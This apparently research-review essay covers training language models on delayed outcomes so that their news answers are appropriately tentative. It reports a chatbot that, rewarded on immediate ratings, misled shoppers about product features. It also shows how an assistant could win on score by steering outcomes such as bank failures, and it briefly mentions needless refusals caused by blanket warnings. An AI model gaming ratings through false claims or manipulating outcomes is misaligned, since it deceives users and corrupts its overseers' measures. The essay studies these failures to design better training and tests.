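Training on yes-or-no outcomes, which are always 0 or 1, can push a model's forecasts towards those extremes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. One question was whether President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. A version of the model produced reasoning that this was extremely unlikely and a forecast probability of 0.000.

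| Training method | Forecasts below 10% or above 90% |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 39.3% |
| GRPO without dividing rewards by their spread | 7.9% |
| About 100,000 questions, with extra safeguards | 13.1% |

Removing the division, which the previous section showed to favour overconfidence, got rid of most of the extreme forecasts. But the model then sometimes switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence or dropped parts of words. The researchers added a program that penalised gibberish, passages in other languages and missing explanations. These problems became less common, although some broken sentences remained.

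The share of extreme forecasts is a poor measure of overconfidence on its own, because some extreme forecasts are justified. Another question was whether London's highest temperature on a given day would fall between 37 and 38°F, and a reasonable forecast for that could easily be below 10%. Calibration error is more informative, and it fell from 0.089 before training to 0.054 and 0.062 in the two best versions, compared with 0.043 for Polymarket's prices.

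A model should often be nearly certain about news claims. If it learned to avoid probabilities above 90%, it would cast doubt on basic facts, such as whether a fire happened. Safeguards should therefore reduce extreme confidence only where the labels show that it is unjustified.

Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, in date order, because repeating questions led to severe overfitting, in which the model learned the particular outcomes instead of how to forecast. OpenForecaster trained on its questions five times and still did well on later events. The two projects used different models and questions, so it isn't clear why repetition hurt only one of them. A trainer can check whether repetition is hurting a model by testing it on later events after each pass, and stop when the results get worse.

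Training the market model took about three days on eight H100 processors. Its best version reached a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a much larger model. Polymarket's prices were still much more accurate, at 0.151.

Replay has also worked on a larger model. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. This was slightly above the best general models in the comparison.

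Mantic researched every question before training began and saved the results for the model to read. Training added about seven points when the model had this research and a tool for building forecasts, compared with three without them. Someone training a model on news claims could see the same pattern, since a model can't learn to tell good reports from bad ones if its saved evidence is too thin.

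### What simulated hindsight can teach

Simulation deals with a different weakness of same-day grading, which is that people often like an answer when they read it and regret it later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with chatbots that advised people on shopping, restaurants and university courses.

In the shopping version, the chatbot sees a table describing three products, and a simulated customer, who might want a television with 8K resolution, has to ask about them. After the conversation, the customer decides whether to buy, and a language model acting as judge compares two such conversations. In hindsight training, the judge is first told what the customer bought and whether the product met their needs, while in ordinary training it compares the conversations without that information.

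The researchers also calculated each customer's real benefit. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product.

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the real benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and benefit both rose, and the chatbot correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

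The team then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. Someone who has just read that twelve people died in a fire similarly can't tell whether the figure will prove correct. If a trainer rewarded the assistant for how much readers liked its answers that day, a confident error could score as well as a careful answer.

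Hindsight works here because the chatbot can't influence the simulator's output. A judge who has to guess whether the customer will be happy relies partly on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains by making false promises. The simulator can generate the consequences without access to the conversation. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator therefore gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead people.

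But a simulator can be impossible to persuade and still be wrong. In the shopping experiment, the product table contained the truth about every television, but nobody has such a table for the fire in the first hour. Asked to continue the story, a simulator might write that three missing workers turn up alive, or that the count stays at twelve, but it has no information about which happened.

If 95% of first death tolls stand in the simulator when only 70% do in reality, the assistant will learn to assign them a 95% probability, just as it would from an overconfident panel of journalists. Running a million simulations would only estimate the simulator's rate more precisely. Somebody has to check real tolls for the assistant to learn the 70% rate.

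Once they have, simulation can be useful. A trainer who knows that a toll fell from twelve to nine could simulate whether the brother of a worker on the morning shift would assume the worst, ignore the news or ring the hospital after reading the poor, over-cautious and good answers. That could help the trainer decide how to word the doubt. The trainer could also generate invented fires in which tolls change as often as in the real records, which would give the model plenty of practice at little cost.

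### Training on events that have not happened yet

In 2026 researchers began to train models on questions whose answers nobody knew yet. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, ran a daily cycle:

1. At 20:00, software collects questions that should resolve the next day, such as what the highest temperature in Dallas will be. It finds about 2,000 on 72 websites and keeps 500.
2. The model makes four attempts at each question, searching the web at least once each time. The software stores its searches, reasoning and stated probability.
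3. At 20:30 the next day, the software looks up the outcomes and gives each stored attempt its Brier reward.
4. It then updates the model using the completed attempts.

The team trained three small models in this way for eight days on two A100 graphics processors. They tested each day's saved versions on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day. Training used only yes-or-no questions, but the models also improved on multiple-choice and numerical ones, unlike the model in Chandak and colleagues' test of question formats.

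The main advantage of live training is that the outcome can't leak, because it doesn't exist yet. The model also learns to search, which it can't do when every question comes with a fixed set of articles. In the fire example, it could learn to find out whether officials had checked the shift list.

Some of the improvement may have come from the models learning to find current betting odds and repeat them. The models could visit prediction markets and betting sites during their searches, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a substantial advantage. Most news claims would have no odds to copy.

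Missing outcomes are a bigger problem for news. Over five days, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no available answer at the scheduled time, and the software discarded them. Discarding unsettled news claims could remove too many false ones, which may take longer to settle. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

Their answers hardly have time to go stale. If the software keeps exactly to its timetable, the model answers each new batch half an hour before it learns from the previous one, so each answer is one round of updates old when its reward arrives. With a three-week wait, answers would be about 21 rounds old, and 42,000 of them would be waiting for a score.

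### Storing the evidence instead of the answer

A trainer can avoid stale answers by saving what the model read and having the current model answer again once the verdict is known. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a forecasting system this way in *Evolving with Open Worlds*. One part searches the web while a question is open and saves what it finds. After the event resolves, a second part learns to forecast from the saved material, practising on it as often as necessary.

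The system collects evidence live and trains on it later by replay. Because it saves the search results before the outcome exists, it also avoids most of the leaks that come from searching for old news.

The gains from training were modest. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on its own successful forecasts in two rounds, as the collection grew from 600 examples to 1,000. Its Brier score fell from 0.651 to 0.636 and then to 0.630. These scores include multiple-choice questions, so they aren't comparable with the yes-or-no scores above. The basic reward in their reinforcement learning depends only on whether the outcome to which the model gave the highest probability came true. A trainer who wants appropriately tentative answers would need to replace that reward with a proper scoring rule.

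These rewards can't train the searching part, because the saved evidence is fixed. Chen and colleagues improve it with written advice. A language model reviews past forecasts and records lessons, such as which sources to consult for a certain kind of question. Advice drawn from 262 forecasts improved the whole system's Brier score from 0.135 to 0.122 without changing the model.

This combination seems the best choice for news. The trainer saves the reports about the fire in the first hour. Three weeks later, the current version of the assistant reads those reports and answers, and the trainer scores the answer immediately. A long wait delays only the first batch. If the trainer saves evidence every day and finalizes labels after 90 days, the first batch is ready after three months, and a new one is ready every day after that.

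Unlike saved answers, saved evidence can also remain useful after the model that collected it is replaced. But Chandak and colleagues point out that a fixed set of questions loses value when newer models have training data from after the events. The next assistant may have been trained on reports that nine people died, so the trainer has to keep collecting evidence on newer events.

The wait is harder to avoid when each round depends on the one before. Chen and colleagues' system writes new questions about whatever the model got wrong, so it needs the results first. They used events that resolve within a day, and warn that questions taking months would make each round slow and expensive. With a 90-day wait, a trainer would get about four rounds a year.

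### Learning something during the wait

News changes while a claim is still open, and some researchers use those changes as feedback. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system that returns to the same open question several times. Each time, it compares its new forecast and reasons with the earlier ones to look for anything it missed. It then updates a short set of written instructions about what to follow, which evidence to check and when to stay unsure. The instructions must not contain a predicted answer.

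On the second day of the fire, such a system might detect that its first answer did not account for how officials counted the dead. It could add an instruction to find out whether officials had checked who was on shift. That would help with its next answer about the fire, before the final report came out.

Later news can also lead the system to the wrong lesson. If police arrest the former employee on day five, the system might infer that it had been too cautious about arson, and the error would become clear only in week three. Wei and colleagues therefore treat these lessons as provisional and check them against the outcome. Their experiments measure how much the instructions help while a question is open, but not how well the final check works.

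Training can also reward good research habits immediately. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) uses a list of criteria to score a model's searches and reasoning along the way. The results depended on how the researchers organised the model's work. With a standard set-up, one of the two training methods left the model worse than the untrained version on 126 market questions, but with the paper's own set-up both did better. The trained models also wrote up to 24% more per question.

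For news, such criteria could include whether the assistant traced thirty articles back to one statement. Like any same-day grading, they could supplement late rewards but not replace them.

### When the assistant affects the outcome

*Future-as-Label* assumes that outcomes are independent of the model. This assumption is reasonable for a research model that nobody consults, but a widely used assistant might influence the events or records it is later scored on. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* lists such self-fulfilling predictions among the main challenges for the field.

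Once a fire is out, an assistant can still affect whether anybody discovers that the first death count was wrong, though not how many people died. A reporter may ring the hospital if the assistant says the count is doubtful, but may not bother if it sounds certain.

Suppose 80% of first tolls are right, and the trainer labels a toll "true" unless somebody finds an error. If the assistant gives tolls no chance of being right, people check and find every error. If it is completely certain, they find only half, with a steady decline in between. For a stated confidence *p*, the share of tolls labelled "true" is then

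> 1 − 0.2 × (1 − *p*/2) = 0.8 + 0.1*p*

An assistant that starts at 80% confidence produces labels that are 88% "true". Training on those labels raises its confidence to 88%, so people check a little less, and the next labels are 88.8% "true". Its confidence settles at about 89%, which matches its labels but is nine points too high for the facts.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named this kind of problem. It proves that, under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining settles down if the predictions affect the data weakly enough. But the example shows that the assistant can still settle on the wrong number.

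The danger is greater when a prediction can change the event itself. Imagine that customers ask an assistant whether their bank is about to fail, and withdraw their money if it says yes. Suppose the bank's chance of failing rises in a straight line from 10% to 90% as the assistant's forecast goes from 0% to 100%:

| Assistant's forecast | Actual chance of failure | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
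|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only the 50% forecast matches the chance of failure that it produces, and it gets the worst score. The assistant does better by making the outcome predictable, and it scores equally well whether that saves the bank or ruins it. *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that when forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast usually isn't the honest one. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, special scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast close to the honest one, but no such rules exist for questions with more than two outcomes.

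One remedy is to score only answers that nobody saw. In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rorke propose an AI that earns a reward only when its answer stays hidden, so it can't gain by influencing people. A news company could choose some stories at random, record the assistant's confidence in them without showing it to anyone, and train on those. Readers of those stories would miss a useful estimate, so the company would want to keep the group small and leave out emergencies.

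Replay gives some of the same protection without any disadvantage to readers. The model being trained writes its answers after the event, so they can't have influenced the outcome. But an earlier version of the assistant may have influenced it, and that becomes more likely as more people use the assistant.

For claims about the past, the better remedy is to check every toll in the training sample, including those nobody has complained about. In the example above, 80% of the labels would then be "true", however confident the assistant sounded. The resolver should also use original records, such as a coroner's list of the dead, and ignore articles that rely on the assistant. For bank runs, panic buying and other events that depend on what people expect, it seems safer to leave the outcome out of the reward.

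Comparing stories where the assistant's confidence was hidden with stories where readers saw it could also show how serious the problem is. If outlets correct first death tolls less often when readers saw it, the assistant is probably affecting its own labels.

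## Testing whether the model has learned to be appropriately tentative

A model trained on delayed outcomes may forecast well but still answer questions about the news badly. No published study appears to have trained an assistant on news claims that publishers later corrected or retracted, so there is no direct evidence that the method makes answers appropriately tentative.

Spangher and colleagues did the closest work, training a model to predict which sentences in an article would change. Its predictions helped GPT-4 avoid the needless refusals that a blanket warning caused, but nobody trained GPT-4 on them. Other studies whose titles sound relevant address different questions. For example, *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) uses "retraction" to mean a model's withdrawal of its own wrong answer.

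### Forecasting an event and judging a report

One typical question in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* was whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before March 15, 2026. A forecaster can consider how long such filings take and what the company has announced. When the question is whether twelve people died in the invented factory fire, any deaths have already happened, and the useful evidence is about the reporting: who counted the dead, how they did it, and whether thirty articles all repeat one statement. A model can become good at questions like the first without learning to look for this evidence.

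The base rates differ too. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) drew 500 forecasting questions from prediction platforms, and only 15% of the answers were "yes". A model that had learned to expect "no" would doubt too many news claims.

A model's numerical forecasts may not show how tentative its written answers about the news will be. It could give a reported death toll a 70% chance of standing and still write "Twelve people died in the fire." *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research finding that models tend to sound decisive rather than express uncertainty. It also cites a study in which models that explained their reasoning stated 94% confidence on average, however good the explanation was.

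OpenForecaster's calibration also improved on factual recall, but the model had to give a number in that test, so the result doesn't show what it would write about an event's first reported death toll.

Tests based on recent news often deliberately leave out claims that are still unsettled, though these matter most here. The question-writing instructions in *LiveNewsBench* (2026), for example, call for answers that are unlikely to change, which makes the answer key more reliable. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) does include unsettled claims, in invented news timelines where later updates revise plausible early reports. But it tests whether a model can keep a summary up to date, not how confident the model is in the early version.

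### Asking the same question at three dates

A suitable test would use events more recent than any of the model's training data. For each event, the tester saves the reports available after an hour, a day and three weeks. The model then answers the same question from each set of reports, in a new conversation each time so that it can't see its earlier answers.

The tester should collect the ordinary written answer first and ask for probabilities in a separate conversation. A model that has just given a probability may write more carefully than it would for someone who only asked how many people died.

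Suppose two models answer questions about 100 fires. Both always repeat the latest official death toll, so they are equally accurate:

| Reports available | Share of tolls that are right | Model A's confidence | Model B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour one | 70% | 86% | 70% |
| Day one | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Week three | 98% | 86% | 98% |
| All 300 answers | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Model A is overconfident by 16 percentage points in the first hour and underconfident by 12 in week three. Only Model B is suitably tentative. A tester who looked only at the last row would miss this, because both models seem perfectly calibrated there. The difference between their Brier scores, 0.120 for Model A and 0.107 for Model B, would also be easy to overlook.

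One hundred fires are enough to reveal Model A's problem, since the margin of error in the first hour is about nine points. Asking about ten claims from each of ten fires would be much less informative, because claims about the same fire tend to turn out false together.

**Confidence in claims that failed.** In the table, 42 of the 300 answers are wrong, and Model B's average confidence in those is 76%. Even a calibrated model is sometimes wrong when it is confident, so the tester should compare this figure with Model B's average confidence in the claims that stood, which is 12 points higher at 88%. Model A's average is 86% for both groups.

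*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) made this comparison in a small audit of claims in biographies. Average confidence was 92% for claims the evidence supported and 83% for those it contradicted, though only five were contradicted. The paper also found that exact-match scoring had marked some correct answers wrong, which makes a model look overconfident. Correcting the labels raised the measured accuracy of two models by three and four points and improved their apparent calibration. A tester should therefore recheck the labels on confident answers marked wrong and on a sample of those marked right.

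A hedge is needless when claims of that kind and age almost always stand, such as the claim that there was a fire. The tester should set the threshold for "almost always" in advance, perhaps at 98%. Counting every caveat on a claim that stood would be unfair, because in the first hour a warning is appropriate for all 100 tolls, including the 70 that turn out to be right.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) splits an answer into separate assertions and uses a language model to judge how decisive each one sounds. It compares that decisiveness with the answering model's confidence, which it estimates from repeated answers. For the fire, it would be better to compare the wording with the model's stated probability, because a model that has read one official statement will answer "twelve" every time and so appear certain.

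People could also read the answers with the model's probabilities removed and estimate how likely each claim is to turn out true. If the model's probability is 70% but readers take "Twelve people died" to mean 95%, the prose overstates the model's confidence by 25 points. The tester should also compare the readers' estimates with the outcomes, since firm prose can make up for a probability that is too low.

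### Why sound revisions can't be predicted

A forecaster who expects to be more doubtful tomorrow should already be more doubtful today. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance to the claim that twelve people had died by 9:40, and knows that officials will check the shift list tonight. If the list confirms the count, the model will raise its confidence to 95%. If it doesn't, confidence will fall to 20%. For 70% to be the right figure now, the first result must have a chance of two in three:

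> 2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 20% = 70%

The model's confidence is twice as likely to rise as to fall, but the fall would be twice as large, so the average change is zero, which statisticians call the martingale property. If the model is 70% confident and can predict that its confidence will fall by ten points on average, its confidence should already be 60%.

The property applies only to a claim with a fixed meaning, which is why this one includes a time. The correct answer to "How many people have died?" can change because an injured worker dies. The tester also has to include claims that publishers didn't retract. If the test uses only retracted claims, even a perfect forecaster's confidence will fall on average, because the tester has selected cases where later news counted against the claim.

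He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test. They fit a straight line to a model's changes in confidence:

> change = *M* × starting confidence + a constant + random error

*M* is zero for a sound forecaster. A positive *M* means that confidence tends to move further in the direction it already leaned, which the researchers call belief entrenchment.

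They tested six models on forecasting questions, online debates about values, and decisions about academic papers, using three kinds of instruction. *M* was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned step by step. It averaged about 0.04 on forecasting questions, so a model starting at 90% would gain about 1.5 points more per step than one starting at 50%. Brier scores in forecasting tended to be worse when *M* was further from zero. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the results differed clearly from zero.

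These models revised their views by reasoning, not by reading new reports, so the study doesn't show how they would react to a new report of a lower death toll. A language model also had to judge their confidence from what they wrote.

Errors in those readings can distort the test. If a reading is too high, the next one will probably be lower, and the model's confidence will seem to have fallen. Suppose a model's true confidence varies across claims by 20 points (one standard deviation) and each reading is off by 10. A perfectly sound model would then have an *M* of −0.2, much further from zero than the forecasting average of 0.04. Averaging ten independent readings would bring it to about −0.02. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns of this bias and corrects for it using the model's earlier readings.

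The same paper uses a second test, which compares how much a forecaster moves with how much uncertainty it resolves. For a probability *p*, the uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), and movement is the sum of the squared changes. In the shift-list example, uncertainty starts at 0.21 and falls to an average of 0.085, a reduction of 0.125. The average movement is also 0.125:

> 2/3 × 0.25² + 1/3 × 0.50² = 0.125

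For a sound forecaster, the sum of squared changes in probability equals the reduction in uncertainty on average, where the uncertainty of a forecast p is p(1 − p). A model that jumps from 70% to 90% after one headline and back to 70% after the next has moved by 0.08 without reducing its uncertainty. If this happens often, the model is overreacting to the news.

Testers can run both checks before anybody knows which claims are true. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) develops a related calibration test that uses only a forecaster's revisions.

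But a model that never revises its confidence would pass both checks. If it still gave the first toll a 70% chance in week three, after reading the final official account, its Brier score would be about 0.21 when it should be close to zero. He and colleagues suggest using their score as a training objective. Used alone, their score would reward a model for ignoring the news, so a trainer would have to combine it with one that measures accuracy against outcomes.

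### How models react to news

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested whether models revise their forecasts by the right amount. They paired yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with news items, producing 1,613 pairs. They took a new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened, and chose the article from the previous week that was most similar to the comment.

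Each model forecast the event twice, first as of the day the question opened and then, given the headline, as of the article's date. The researchers compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the forecast of Metaculus's human users. They used the human forecast instead of the final outcome because a forecaster can be right to raise its estimate of an event that then doesn't happen.

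The best of the six models agreed with the crowd on whether to raise, lower or keep its forecast in only 35% of cases. All six made forecasts further from the crowd's after reading the news than before. They did better when asked only which way the news should move the forecast, with the best model agreeing with the crowd 49% of the time. The models seem to judge the direction of a change better than its size.

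Giving the models more news did not reliably help. When the researchers supplied all the updates so far instead of only the latest one, agreement fell from 35% to 32% for one of the larger models and from 34% to 30% for the other, and hardly changed for the smallest. Showing the models the crowd's forecast didn't help either.

Some of the disagreement may come from the method. The crowd had seen everything published since the question opened, while in the main test the model saw one headline. The models also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, but even a tiny shift by the crowd counted as a change, so a model could be marked wrong for sensibly keeping its answer the same. All six models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading assistants.

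Human forecasts are also an imperfect guide. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) studied live betting on basketball games and found that prices moved too little at first, then drifted in a predictable direction for several minutes. A model trained to copy such prices would learn to react too slowly.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, suggest one reason extra news may not help. They had models play households and company bosses revising their expectations. When several pieces of information arrived together, the models gave each one less weight. Fine-tuning reduced the biases in the models' expectations but did not remove them.

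Another approach is to revise the forecast after each report. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a version in which a model rates how typical a piece of news would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not. Software uses the ratings to adjust the odds. For example, a claim with a 70% probability has odds of 7 to 3. If a hospital's report is four times as likely when the claim is false, the odds become 7 to 12, or about 37%. Copies of one statement would have to count as a single report.

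Karkar and Chopra (2026) also found that models give recent headlines too much weight. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, they gave four models 150 forecasting questions from 2025. They tested each question without news and with up to ten news snippets from before it was written. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on June 13. Without news, a model correctly answered no. After reading that the index was "flirting with 6000" and setting records, it switched to yes.

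Rumours had a similar effect. A model was 85% confident that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines suggesting that such a rise was likely, it became 65% confident that tariffs would exceed that level. The headlines reported a possibility, and the rise never took effect. An assistant could make the same mistake when it reads that police "are expected to charge" a suspect.

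The effect of news varied by subject. All four models became more accurate on finance, while three of the four became less accurate on entertainment and on technology. Over all 150 questions, GPT-5 improved from 94 right answers to 99, and the other three models each got three to six fewer right. Changes that small could be chance, so the evidence for overreaction comes mainly from the models' written reasoning in particular cases. A wrong answer after reading a headline also doesn't necessarily show overreaction, because good evidence can point to the wrong answer.

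Lu and Zhang found a larger effect in a model with seven billion parameters. Adding retrieved news worsened its Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250 and raised its average forecast from 33% to 49%, although only 15% of the events happened. The average forecast tended to rise with the number of articles. Having the model forecast from each article separately and taking the median improved the score to 0.222.

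The model's forecasts also didn't depend on who had published an article. Lu and Zhang gave it identical invented articles labelled as coming from major news agencies or obscure websites, and its forecasts moved by about 21 points with either label. A tester could add a version of this to the three-date test by changing only the named source of a first death toll. The model's confidence should fall when the source changes from the fire service to an unknown blog.

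Adding news may do the most harm when coverage is heaviest. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) looked at prediction markets on which side would control territory in a conflict. Adding news did the most harm between a week and a month before a market settled, when English-language coverage was densest.

Models may revise their forecasts too little in response to some evidence and too much in response to recent headlines, for instance by ignoring an official recount but reacting strongly to a vivid rumour. Rewarding larger revisions to fix the first problem would make the second worse. Ye and colleagues told their forecasting agent that "numerical movement is not evidence of a good update" and allowed it to leave its forecast unchanged.

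### How good AI forecasters are now

The best AI forecasters are much stronger than the models in these studies. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in a Metaculus comparison that summer. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

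Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. Combining more bots didn't help, and a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that in late August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, where they compete with the public. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the bots.

ForecastBench, a separate test, compares AI forecasts with those of "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in July 2026 that it could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters by accuracy (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

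Some of this success may come from copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for some questions, and *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI tied to market prices will move whenever the market does, while superforecasters can resist salient news. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in that conclusion. An assistant judging a first death toll would usually have no market price to copy.

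These results show that AI can make accurate forecasts, but they are weaker evidence that it revises them well. Metaculus (2026) notes that its normal bot tournaments "do not require updating", so a bot could match the professionals with a single forecast per question, without having to revise it after a correction.

### Withdrawn and conflicting reports

Newer tests of updating show that a model can change its answer too readily when somebody withdraws evidence. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open models to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. In one example, candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so B is still the right choice after the researchers withdraw B's priority.

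All the models answered correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93% of the time when the answer should change, but only 47% of the time when it should stay the same. Having the models write out brief reasoning raised the 47% to 75%. Across this and three other tasks, telling models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only about three points on average when the answer should stay the same.

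The same could happen with news. Suppose an article puts the fire's death toll at nine, and the newspaper later retracts the article because the reporter invented a quotation. If the official list of victims still has nine names, the assistant should keep the figure. A model trained mostly on retracted claims could learn to drop anything that a retracted article mentioned. The three-date test should therefore include retractions that leave a claim well supported.

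Park and colleagues found that targeted training greatly improved a model's performance on the task it had practised, with smaller and less consistent gains on the others. Although these were all reasoning tasks rather than news, the result is a reason to test an assistant on kinds of event missing from its training. An assistant trained on claims about fires, for example, could be tested on claims about ferry accidents.

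Even leading models have trouble when reports conflict. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined the mistakes of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate models in their test. The models had often found the right evidence, but other pages misled them. Suzgun and colleagues had instead traced most chatbot errors to the search, but their questions were usually about one detail from one article.

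Hu and colleagues also found that in two earlier tests, nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one, so a model could succeed by always believing the newest. A test about the fire should include late reports that are wrong, such as a magazine feature from week three that still says twelve people died. It could also include questions with a false premise, such as "Why did the employee start the fire?" when that employee has been cleared.

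Answer keys go out of date too. Changes to the facts or the supporting web pages caused 86% of the errors that Hu and colleagues found in existing keys. Each answer in the three-date test therefore needs a date and a saved source.

Finally, the tester should repeat part of the test in one long conversation, as if a user had followed the story for three weeks. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing strategic games revised their beliefs roughly as probability theory requires, but less well as the games went on. An assistant that handles each day's reports well in a new conversation may do worse when it also has to account for everything it said before.
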